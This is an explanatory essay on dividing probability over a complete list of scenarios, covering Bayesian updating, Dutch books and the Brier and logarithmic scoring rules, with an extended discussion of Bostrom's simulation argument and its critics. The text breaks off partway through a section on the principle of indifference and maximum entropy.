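# Assigning Probabilities to a Complete Set of Scenarios When No One Knows Which Is True

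## What it means to divide probability over a complete list of scenarios

Forecasters and philosophers can sometimes list every possible answer to a question without knowing which is true, just as a doctor may be sure that one of three illnesses explains a fever before any test comes back. The best-known case in philosophy is the simulation argument. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that at least one of three claims about advanced civilisations and simulated minds is true, without settling which. People who write about the future of AI use similar lists. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues called all four plausible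 and declined to assign probabilities.

People who agree on a complete list of scenarios, and on every fact behind it, can still disagree about how probable each scenario is.

### Shares that add up to one

A *scenario* is one way things could be or turn out. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A *partition* is a list of scenarios that covers every possibility without overlap, so exactly one of them is true.

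Suppose a city is building a tram line that will open on time, open up to a year late, or open later than that or never. These three scenarios form a partition. A councillor has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in them, respectively. Her credences sum to one because she is certain that exactly one of the scenarios will happen, and each credence is a share of that certainty. Her credence that the line will miss its opening date is the sum of her credences in the last two scenarios, 0.5.

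Now suppose her credences were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 1.1. Each scenario has a ticket that pays $100 if the scenario comes true, and she thinks a fair price for each ticket is $100 times her credence. She will therefore buy all three, for $50, $40 and $20. She has spent $110 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses $10 whatever happens to the tram. If her credences summed to 0.9, she would lose $10 by selling the tickets at the prices she thinks fair.

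Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a version with two outcomes, and also the usual complaints. Someone who hates gambling may refuse a ticket at any price, however confident she is. And a sure loss of money is a practical reason for tidying up one's beliefs, where one might have hoped for a reason that had to do with truth. (There is one, but it needs a measure of accuracy, so it has to wait for the scoring rules below.)

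Many different assignments of credence sum to one. Three scenarios could get 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, or a third each. It therefore helps to distinguish three tasks: showing that a list is complete, deciding how much probability each item gets, and finding out which item is true. Someone who proves "A or B or C" has completed only the first. The proof fixes her credence in the whole disjunction (the "or" claim) at 1, but it doesn't determine how to divide that credence among A, B and C. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom says explicitly that his own argument establishes only the disjunction.

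People also confuse dividing the probability with finding out which scenario is true. A councillor with a credence of 0.98 in "on time" has not discovered that the line will open on time. If her confidence is well judged, she will be wrong about one time in fifty when she is this confident.

### When the items overlap

If we know only that at least one of a set of claims is true, rather than exactly one, their probabilities can sum to more than 1. Suppose an auditor persuades the councillor that the city's new library will open late, go over budget, or both. Her credence that it will open late is 0.7, and her credence that it will go over budget is 0.6. These sum to 1.3, but she has made no mistake, because the sum counts the case in which both happen twice. Since she is certain that at least one will happen, the extra 0.3 must be her credence that both will.

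To get a partition, she splits the overlap off:

- late but within budget: 0.4
- over budget but on time: 0.3
- late and over budget: 0.3

The general method is to list every combination of the claims being true or false, then remove the combinations that cannot happen. If the auditor had not persuaded her that at least one of the two claims was true, she would also need a fourth item, "neither". With three overlapping claims of which at least one is true, up to seven combinations remain. A simpler method keeps three items: "A", "B without A", and "C without A or B". But "B without A" is narrower than B, so if the item is still labelled "B", a reader who sees 20% next to it will take that for the probability of B.

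Many published scenario lists are not partitions. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for AI, from a slowdown to a take-off, and warns that they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The likelihood of each is outside its scope. Officials can still use the five to test a policy against different futures, but dividing 100 percentage points among them would not make sense, because more than one could happen, or none.

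An incomplete list of scenarios can be made complete by asking which scenario will be closest to what happens. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave probabilities that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario would "most closely match" the world in 2030. Barring ties, exactly one scenario will be the closest match, so the probabilities can sum to one. But each label then covers more than its description. For example, "slow" also includes worlds much slower than the one described.

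### Changing the shares when evidence comes in

A person's *prior* is the set of credences she holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. In the tram line example, the councillor's prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the contractor misses the first big construction deadline, she needs to judge how probable that was under each scenario before she can use the news. She might put the probability at 0.2 if the line opens on time (projects do catch up), 0.4 if it is up to a year late, and 0.9 if it is later than that.

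| Scenario | Prior | Chance of a missed deadline in that scenario | Prior × chance | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Up to a year late | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Later, or never | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The products in the fourth column are her prior credences in pairs of events: on time *and* a missed deadline, and so on. Together they come to 0.40, which was her prior credence that the contractor would miss the deadline at all. The other 0.60 belonged to possibilities in which he met it. Those are now dead, so she drops them to zero and scales up what remains by dividing each product by 0.40. In symbols, for scenarios H₁ to Hₙ and evidence E:

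P(Hᵢ given E) = P(E given Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) ÷ [the sum of P(E given Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ) over every scenario j]

This is Bayes' theorem for a partition. Completeness matters in the final division. If she had left out a scenario, its product would be missing from the sum, and all the remaining scenarios would come out too probable.

Evidence that is equally probable in every scenario changes none of the probabilities, however dramatic it is. A scenario with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. For the other scenarios, the result always depends on the prior. Suppose a colleague agrees with every number in the third column but began with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After the same missed deadline, he has about 0.07, 0.20 and 0.74 (which sum to 1.01 because of rounding), so the two still disagree about the tram even though they agree on how to interpret the news.

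### Grading the forecast afterwards

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The oldest one still in wide use comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by reporting whatever would score well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a penalty that would give them no reason to do this. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probability of each item in the partition and its outcome, which is 1 for the item that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

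If the tram line opens eight months late, the councillor's original forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78. Assigning a third to each scenario would have scored 0.67 whichever scenario occurred, so her forecast did slightly worse than an uninformative one. One occasion proves little, and Brier averaged scores over many. In his illustration, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on average. It rained on three of those ten occasions, and a forecast of 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

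(For yes-or-no questions there is a shorter version in circulation, the squared gap for "yes" alone. It runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of Brier's figure, so a Brier score of 0.2 means little until one knows which version produced it.)

The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the scenario that came true. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the councillor's penalty for her 0.3 is 1.20. If she had given the true scenario 0.9, the penalty would have been 0.11; at 0.01 it would have been 4.61, and at zero it would have been infinite. Some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better, which ranks forecasts the same way.

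These rules reward honesty, but not every scoring rule does. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the probability she gave to the scenario that happens. If the councillor believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and reports exactly that, she expects a reward of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. If she claims to be certain of "on time", she expects 0.5, so she does better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) therefore class this linear rule as improper in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, despite its intuitive appeal. A rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting her real credences.

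Brier's rule passes this test because the councillor expects the lowest penalty when she reports what she believes. Given her own probabilities, she expects a penalty of 0.62 if she is honest, 0.67 if she reports equal shares, and 1.00 if she pretends to be certain. Her expected penalty is always 0.62 plus the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities she reports and the ones she believes, and that sum is zero only when the two sets match. The logarithmic score works the same way but measures the gap differently. Honest reports can still be inaccurate, so a sincere forecaster with foolish credences will score badly.

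The two rules can also disagree about which forecaster did better. Suppose the line opens three years late, and one forecaster had said 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 while another had said 0.75, 0.03 and 0.22. The second does better under the logarithmic score, having given the true scenario slightly more probability. The first does better under Brier's rule, with a lower penalty (0.96 against 1.17), because that rule also counts how much probability the second put on a single wrong scenario. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that such disagreements over imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data. Among the large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses Brier's rule and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

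Brier's penalty also provides the missing argument for shares that sum to one, and this argument does not rely on bets. If the faulty credences from earlier, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, are each lowered by 1/30, they sum to one, and the penalty falls by 1/300 whichever scenario comes true. Someone whose credences do not sum to one could therefore have been closer to the truth in every scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1998 paper by the philosopher James Joyce for the general form of this argument.

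### Where the disagreements begin

Most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who reason this way, accept the rules for adding and updating probabilities but disagree about the prior. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, and many hold that a person with no reason to favour one scenario over another should give them equal probabilities. The oldest dispute about the prior is whether ignorance can justify a number as definite as one third for each of three scenarios.

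If informed people are confident of different items on the same list, perhaps each of them should keep some minimum probability on every item. There are two reasons to avoid zero: no evidence can raise it, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if that item turns out to be true. Neither is a reason to prefer a minimum of 10% to one in a million. Some Bayesians doubt that a single number is needed, and would let the councillor give a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6.

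Equal shares also depend on the choices of whoever writes the list. On the three-item tram list, "on time" gets a probability of one third. On a list with only "on time" and "late", it gets one half, even though nothing about the tram has changed. Real lists involve many such choices. For the first edition of its AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely.

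## The simulation argument and its three possibilities

The simulation argument is about civilisations that reach roughly our level of technology. Some of them may later become "posthuman", which is Bostrom's word for having most of the technology that physical law and available materials allow. A posthuman civilisation could run *ancestor-simulations*, computer re-creations of its own past that are detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of these claims is true:

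- *Early end*: almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
- *No interest*: almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations.
- *Simulated majority*: almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom numbers the claims, and the names are only labels. None of them is quite the claim that we live in a simulation. Even if most observers are simulated, we need an extra principle to decide how confident we should be that we are simulated, and most of the philosophical objections are to that step.

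### From brains to a formula

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the idea that consciousness doesn't require a biological brain and that a computer running the right processes could have it too. He needs only a modest version of this idea, that copying the computations of a human brain in fine detail, say synapse by synapse, would produce experience. He doesn't need to claim that every machine that behaves like a person is conscious. He takes the assumption as given, so the argument doesn't apply for readers who reject it.

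Most of the computing needed for a simulated history would go into simulating people's brains. Scaling up from a piece of retinal tissue whose function researchers have reproduced on computers gives an estimate of about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a whole brain. Another estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. The senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so simulating their input would take little computing compared with running the brain. The surrounding world could also take little, because it only has to look right to the people inside. The simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, and fill in the microscopic world when someone uses a microscope. Bostrom therefore thinks that critics who calculate the computing needed to simulate a whole universe have misunderstood the argument.

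Bostrom estimates the operations in the entire mental history of humankind by multiplying the 100 billion people who have lived by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and the estimated operations per second for one brain. He reports a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶. The factors he lists actually multiply to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, but the tenfold difference doesn't matter much, and he says that even an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs engineers can already describe, might do 10⁴² operations per second. On Bostrom's totals, it could run between a million and a billion human histories every second.

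The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If an average of H people live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman, then for every H unsimulated people there are f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. H cancels, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is:

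f_sim = f_P f_I N_I ÷ (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

| f_P | f_I | N_I | f_P × f_I × N_I | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁶ | 100 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁶ | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 1,000 | 0.999 |

In the top row, one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and one in a hundred of those runs simulations, yet 99% of people are simulated. Making both fractions ten times smaller lowers the figure to a half, but it rises again if each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations instead of a million. Since Bostrom thinks N_I is enormous, f_sim can stay well below one only if f_P or f_I is extremely small, which is enough to prove the three-part conclusion. How small the fraction must be depends on N_I, so "almost no civilisations" has no fixed meaning.

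Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out a mistake in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, and nobody seems to have noticed it before then. The formula uses one average, H, for all civilisations. But ancestor-simulations re-create only the histories of civilisations that became posthuman, and those histories might be unusually short. Suppose one civilisation has 990 billion people and dies out, while another has 1 billion people, becomes posthuman and simulates its history ten times. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 5/6, but only 10 billion of the 1,001 billion people live in simulations, which is about 1%.

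Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. One is to assume that civilisations which never run many simulations have, on average, at most a million times as many people in their pre-posthuman phase as those which do. This is a weak assumption. If the simulating civilisations had about 100 billion people in that phase, as ours has had so far, the others would have to average more than 10¹⁷ to violate it. That would take five million generations of 20 billion people, or about 100 million years without dying out or becoming posthuman.

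The other repair uses our place in history. It ranks people by how close their birth was to the making of the first 1 MHz processor. Any history that gets far enough has exactly one person with rank one billion, however many people lived in it. If you have that rank, the long histories of failed civilisations no longer dominate the count, because each contains only one person with your rank.

A later manuscript, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, claims that both repairs contain serious errors and that the argument is much less impressive once its vague words for size are defined exactly. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because what counts as "almost no" depends heavily on N_I. But the objections that follow would apply even if the formula had no errors.

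### The bland indifference principle

Suppose we knew that 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Under Bostrom's bland indifference principle, our credence that we are simulated should then be 0.99, provided that nothing else we know bears on which group we are in. More generally, Cr(SIM given f_sim = x) = x, where Cr is credence, SIM is the hypothesis that one lives in a simulation, and f_sim is the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations.

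Bostrom uses an analogy with "junk DNA". Suppose 60% of people carry a certain sequence that only a laboratory test can detect. Before taking the test, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. People's lives and minds differ, but none of those differences correlates with the sequence, so they don't help you tell whether you have it. He thinks being simulated is like this, as long as we can't predict how the experiences of simulated people would differ from those of the originals.

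He gives two supporting arguments. First, if nearly all people were simulated and everyone bet on whether they were, nearly everyone who followed the principle would win. Second, if *all* people were simulated, you could deduce that you were, so it would be strange if your credence didn't approach certainty as the fraction rose from 98% to 99.9% to 99.9999%.

The principle covers only how to divide your credence among people you might be, once you know how many there are of each kind. Bostrom states that it doesn't in general require you to be indifferent between hypotheses just because you lack evidence about which is true. He restricts it because broader principles of indifference lead to paradoxes.

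So we can't use the principle to work out how probable early end, no interest and a simulated majority are. These are claims about how civilisations develop, and we have no data showing that a third of universes turned out each way. Anyone who gives the three possibilities equal credence needs a separate reason.

### How Bostrom divides his credence

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that, given how little we know, it seems sensible to "apportion one's credence roughly evenly" between the three possibilities. He gives no further argument for this and doesn't claim that the bland indifference principle supports it. He seems to be judging that the evidence on each possibility is weak.

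The three possibilities also pose a technical difficulty, because they are not a partition. Early end and no interest can both be true, and so can even early end and a simulated majority. For example, if one civilisation in a million becomes posthuman and each of those runs 10¹² simulations, simulated people outnumber the rest a million to one. A roughly even split makes sense only if the possibilities are read as mutually exclusive.

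Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, interprets Bostrom as having a credence of about 1/3 in a simulated majority, and points out that this is compatible with a credence of 2/3 in not being simulated. Bostrom (2009) similarly writes in *The Simulation Argument*, "I believe that we are probably not simulated." Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 paper by Bostrom for a figure of about 20% and David Chalmers for about 25%.

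In the FAQ, Bostrom is more guarded. He gives the hypothesis that we are simulated a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He thinks each of the three possibilities should get a non-negligible probability, since there is no very strong evidence for or against any of them. He has also noticed that people who accept the argument often say it is obvious which possibility is true, but disagree about which one it is. He thinks many of them, and maybe all, are overconfident.

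The FAQ's position is weaker than the even split. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three possibilities are consistent with the FAQ but not with the conclusion of the 2003 paper. The FAQ's position is also easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on how many possibilities are on the list.

### One third, one half or one quarter

If the only reason for assigning 1/3 to each possibility is that there are three of them, the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges the early end and no interest possibilities because in both, nobody runs simulations with conscious people in them. That leaves two hypotheses, and he starts with a credence of 1/2 in each.

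Someone else could instead count "both early end and no interest" as a separate case. Her list then has four items: only early end, only no interest, both, and neither. Equal shares give 1/4 to "neither", the case with the simulated majority. She would also get 1/4 by treating "do civilisations become posthuman?" and "do they care to simulate?" as two independent coin tosses. So three people with the same evidence and the same attitude to it can arrive at 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4.

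Kipping starts from even odds and calculates the probability that we live in base reality, the one that no computer is running. If there are no simulations, we certainly do. He pictures any simulations that exist as a family tree. The base civilisation runs λ simulations, a fraction p of those run λ simulations each, and so on, until there isn't enough computing power for another generation.

Take λ = 10, p = 0.5 and a tree of three generations, counting base reality as the first. There are 10 simulated realities in the second generation. Five of them run 10 each, which makes 50 in the third. Base reality is then one of 61. Kipping averages over the two hypotheses:

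P(base reality) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/61 ≈ 0.508

In general, with N simulated realities, the probability of being in base reality is 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)). It is always above one half, so the probability that we live in a simulation is always below one half, though it gets very close when N is large. (One sentence in Kipping's discussion has this backwards and puts *base reality* below 50%, which contradicts his equations and his abstract.)

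He then asks whether it matters that we haven't run any such simulations ourselves. It matters very little. If nobody ever runs simulations, we were certain to have none. In the example tree, 55 of the 61 realities have none either, so the observation favours the hypothesis of no simulations only slightly, and the probability of base reality rises from 0.508 to 0.526. Starting to run simulations would matter a great deal, because it would refute the hypothesis that nobody ever does. Six of the 61 realities in the tree run simulations and only one of them is base reality, so the probability would fall to 1/6. In a larger tree it would fall much further.

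Kipping uses the calculation to argue against a popular claim, which he illustrates with Elon Musk's remark that there is a one-in-a-billion chance that we live in base reality. He is right that such odds depend on assuming that the simulations exist, and Bostrom would agree. But Kipping's ceiling of one half comes from his prior. If he had started with a credence of 1/3 that the simulations exist, the same steps would have given a ceiling of 1/3. He allows that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, since it is more complex than the alternative.

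### Evidence about the possibilities themselves

Someone can avoid depending on the list by looking for evidence that favours one possibility over another. In Bostrom's example, if our own civilisation came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, early end would become less probable and the other two possibilities more probable. Suppose someone started with equal probabilities for three mutually exclusive cases, and this outcome were a tenth as likely under early end as under either of the others. She would end with about 5% for early end and 48% for each of the others. Discovering a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation would shift credence towards early end.

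Harris argues that we already have a reason to favour the no-interest possibility. Simulations can contain further simulations, but every layer runs on the computers of base reality, which are finite. A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is in base reality therefore takes a risk when it creates conscious simulated people. Those people may create simulations of their own, and so on, until the computers in base reality run out of capacity and everything running on them stops. Or the people who run those computers may foresee the danger and end the simulation first.

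An obvious objection is that civilisations don't always avoid risks to their survival. Ours has built nuclear weapons and warmed the climate. Harris replies that those are largely collective action problems, in which each country has a reason to do what is bad for all of them. Here, each civilisation has a selfish reason to hold back, regardless of what the others do. A civilisation that has lasted long enough to run simulations has also probably learned some caution.

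Simulated people can outnumber everyone else even if most posthuman civilisations run no simulations. In the top row of the table above, 99% run none, and simulated people still outnumber the others a hundred to one. As Bostrom stressed in 2003, the "no interest" possibility therefore requires almost every posthuman civilisation either to contain no rich individual who wants to run simulations or to have laws that reliably stop such people. He also suggests in the FAQ that simulators could prevent simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, in which case layers of simulations within simulations would never accumulate.

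Harris's argument also partly undermines itself. The fear of being switched off makes sense only for people who think they may be simulated. If nearly everyone is too afraid to run simulations, then nearly everyone lives in base reality and has nothing to fear. Harris mentions that Preston Greene, whose work on the risk of termination he builds on, found the decision unstable for a related reason. The argument is a reason to move some credence towards no interest, but not to treat the remainder as negligible.

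### Does the fraction tell us anything about ourselves?

Other critics attack the bland indifference principle. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) asks what general rule could justify it. The rule can't be that my credence in having any property should match the fraction of people who have it, because I may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that I do.

Weatherson uses an invented property to show that limiting the rule to properties I'm unsure about doesn't help. In the example, a woman once stubbed her toe in circumstances so peculiar that she is almost sure nobody else has had the same experience. A *suman* is a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Since almost nobody has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans. If more than 90% of people are simulated, the rule gives the woman a credence above 0.9 in being simulated and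 above 0.85 in being a suman. Her credence in being both must then be at least 0.75. But she knows she can't be both, because she has had the experience and no simulated suman has.

The rule might still hold for her prior probabilities, before she learns anything about herself. The suman example would then not count against it, since she doesn't yet know about the toe. But Bostrom would need a further premise, that everything she later learns is equally probable whether or not she is simulated. Weatherson sees no good reason to believe this. Her evidence may include more than how things feel to her. Perhaps someone who sees a real dagger has evidence that a simulated person, who only seems to see one, lacks. And even if she has no reason to think that the evidence favours either side, that doesn't give her a reason to think it is neutral.

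Thomas reports two replies. Bostrom argues that in a world where most people are simulated, illusions are everywhere, and someone who knows this can't take her perceptions at face value. Chalmers and Bostrom also suggest that a person in a rich enough simulation really does have eyes, in the only sense she has ever given the word, so having eyes is no evidence about whether she is simulated. These replies answer the points about daggers and eyes fairly well. They don't fully answer Weatherson's last point, and he needs to show only that it is permissible for a person to remain confident that she is human.

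Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, raises a different objection. To derive the three possibilities, Bostrom has to trust scientific evidence about what computers can do, including computers the size of planets. To apply the bland indifference principle, he has to suppose that our evidence doesn't show whether we have real human hands. It is odd to trust the first kind of evidence while doubting the second. And if we are simulated, the simulators' laws of physics may be quite unlike ours, so evidence from our world may not show what their computers can do.

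In the FAQ, Bostrom answers this kind of objection by considering two cases. If we aren't simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works as before. If we are, then simulations are obviously possible, and he concludes that the third possibility is true. Birch, who knew an earlier version of this reply, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because we could be simulated even if simulated people are rare. This could happen if simulating one person took a computer the size of a galaxy. The reply therefore shows only that at least one of four possibilities is true, the original three or "I am simulated".

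Birch thinks that expanding the list to four possibilities means no one is forced to take simulation seriously anymore, but this seems hasty. Suppose someone gives the early-end and no-interest possibilities a combined probability of 0.7. If the list is complete, the remaining 0.3 must go to cases in which she is simulated or most people are. By the bland indifference principle, which Birch grants at this stage, she is almost certainly simulated if most people are. So nearly all of the 0.3 still goes to her being simulated.

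Birch also raises a more serious objection, that someone who doubts her evidence about physics must also consider whether she is a brain in a vat or the victim of an evil demon. The list of three possibilities leaves these out, and some of the 0.3 may belong to them.

### Two arguments with one name

Part of the difficulty, which emerged in later discussion, is that there are two simulation arguments. In one, a woman starts with her ordinary beliefs about the world, adds that her descendants will run simulations, and finds that she can't tell whether she is in the original world or in one of the simulations.

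This works only if some simulated people have the same evidence as she does, and usually none will. Suppose there is a chipped green mug on her desk that no historian will record. According to her picture, no simulated person sees that mug, so she can immediately tell which person in the picture she is. Using the mug this way is as legitimate as counting her fingers would be if the law allowed her descendants to simulate only people with six fingers on each hand, even though it feels like cheating.

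In the other argument, she compares several possible worlds. Suppose she knows that there is one unsimulated twenty-first century and four simulated ones, and that exactly one of the five contains a woman with a chipped green mug. Before seeing anything, she has no reason to expect the mug in the unsimulated century rather than in any particular simulated one. She therefore gives a prior of 1/5 to each of five possible worlds with the same structure, one for each century that could contain the mug. Seeing the mug rules out none of them, so her credence in being unsimulated remains 1/5.

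This version has an answer to Birch. The five worlds have the same general structure but differ in the woman's place in it, so she trusts her picture of the structure and doubts only her own place. However, she is now being indifferent between hypotheses about what the world is like, and Bostrom avoided the problems with this by applying his principle only to the question of which person one is. Which worlds have "the same structure" depends on how she describes them, just as equal shares depend on how someone lists the possibilities.

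### Starting from the assumption that we are not simulated

Thomas's version of the argument avoids Birch's objection in another way. The usual argument that we are probably simulated requires evidence that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. That evidence is hard to get, because if we are simulated, we know very little about the world outside the simulation. Thomas therefore starts by supposing that we are *not* simulated. If so, our evidence about computers and human motives is about the real world, and we can use it to estimate how many simulated people there will be for each unsimulated person. The estimate includes only people living on something like twenty-first-century Earth.

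The estimate can make a large ratio unlikely, as long as the *expected* ratio, the average weighted by probability, is high. In Thomas's example, if I am not simulated, there is a 0.9 probability that nobody ever simulates people like me, and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds of my being simulated are then at least 10 to 1.

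I assign one unit of probability to the case in which the simulations exist and I am unsimulated. The case in which there are no simulations gets nine units because, given that I am unsimulated, it is nine times as likely as the first case. The case in which the simulations exist and I am in one gets 100 units, because there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. Being simulated therefore gets 100 of the 110 units, a credence of about 0.91.

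The 90% chance of no simulations applies only if I am not simulated. Over all the cases, the hypothesis of no simulations gets 9 units out of 110, or about 8%, which is consistent with a 91% chance of being in a simulation.

Kipping instead gives "no simulations" an overall probability of 1/2. With 100 simulated realities, this implies that *if* we are in base reality, the probability of no simulations is about 99%. With a million, it is about 99.9999%. Bostrom's even split has a similar consequence, which he accepts. He ends his 2003 paper by saying that unless we now live in a simulation, our descendants will almost certainly never run one.

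Bostrom and Kipping disagree with Thomas about which credences should be moderate. Bostrom and Kipping have moderate credences about what happens to civilisations in general, so they have to be nearly certain that there will be no simulations if we are unsimulated. Thomas has moderate credences about what our descendants would do if we are unsimulated, and so has to be confident that we are simulated. Both sets of credences are consistent, and the bland indifference principle gives no reason to fix one of these numbers before the other. A critic of Thomas can say that anyone who has understood Bostrom's argument should lower the 0.1. Thomas can answer that the ordinary evidence about computers and motives supports 0.1, and that a philosophical argument shouldn't make it a thousand times smaller.

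Thomas's argument also requires that we have little other relevant evidence, and Thomas discusses a possible exception. We seem to know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably fake most of that. If we compare ourselves only with people in worlds that really are like this, few simulated people qualify, and the expected ratio drops. If we use a wider comparison group, the age and emptiness of our universe are extra evidence that we are not simulated.

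Thomas tentatively responds that our evidence may consist only of appearances, or that we can't know the universe is as it looks when the appearances make simulation likely. This returns to Weatherson's question about what our evidence is. An extremely high expected ratio could also outweigh a good deal of opposing evidence.

Thomas also disputes Bostrom and Kipping's shared claim that running our own simulations would show that we are probably simulated. Suppose people in base reality run 100 simulated worlds, and people in each of those run 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, counting base reality, only 101 contain any simulations. Simulated people would therefore rarely find simulations running in their own world, whereas people in base reality certainly would.

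The effect on someone's credence that she is unsimulated depends on what she believed before. If she was already sure that this tree of simulations existed, her credence rises from 1 in 10,101 to 1 in 101. If she began with Kipping's even odds, it falls from just over one half to 1 in 101.

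## Equal probability for scenarios that evidence does not separate

The *principle of indifference* assigns equal credence to scenarios when no evidence favours one over another. It is older and broader than Bostrom's bland indifference principle. The credences it assigns depend on how someone lists the scenarios, as with the probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 for a simulated majority. Critics have raised this objection since the nineteenth century, but the principle still has able defenders.

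### The case for equal shares

Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible". By this he meant cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of" (quoted in Norton, 2008, *Ignorance and Indifference*).

Laplace knew that people could count the wrong cases. To find the probability of at least one head in two coin tosses, d'Alembert had counted three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, tails twice) and arrived at 2/3. Laplace replied that heads on the first toss is as probable as the other two cases together. The equally possible cases are the four sequences of two tosses, and three of them contain a head, so the probability is 3/4.

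The usual argument for giving equally uncertain scenarios equal probability treats a probability as a measure of how much reason someone has to believe a claim. If she has no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, then she has equal reason to believe both, and nothing could justify unequal credences. Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, thinks this is close to true by definition, though it assumes that an amount of reason is a quantity. Roger White defends a similar principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). Two claims are evidentially symmetric for a person if her evidence supports neither more than the other, and White holds that she should then be equally confident in both.

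The principle has also worked in practice. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, notes that James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by judging which arrangements of molecules were equally possible. Experiments confirmed the prediction, even though it had seemed to contradict common sense. People who calculate the odds of a poker hand make the same kind of judgement about the possible orders of the cards.

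Keynes, who gave the principle its name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), thought it needed a restriction. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Equal shares give France 1/3. If we list only "France" and "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. Keynes's solution was to apply the principle only to alternatives that don't divide into further alternatives of the same kind. The British Isles divide into two countries, so the shorter list is ineligible. (France divides into regions, but regions aren't countries.)

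This restriction disqualifies most lists of scenarios, because a scenario such as "slow progress" divides into slower and less slow progress, and each of those divides again. Keynes accepted that many probabilities have no numerical value. Broad (1922), reviewing the *Treatise*, reports Keynes's view that we can measure probabilities only in the "comparatively rare cases" where the possibilities split into exclusive and equally probable alternatives, as in games of chance.

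Jaynes had another way to reach equal shares, the principle of *maximum entropy*. The entropy of the credences p₁ to pₙ is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

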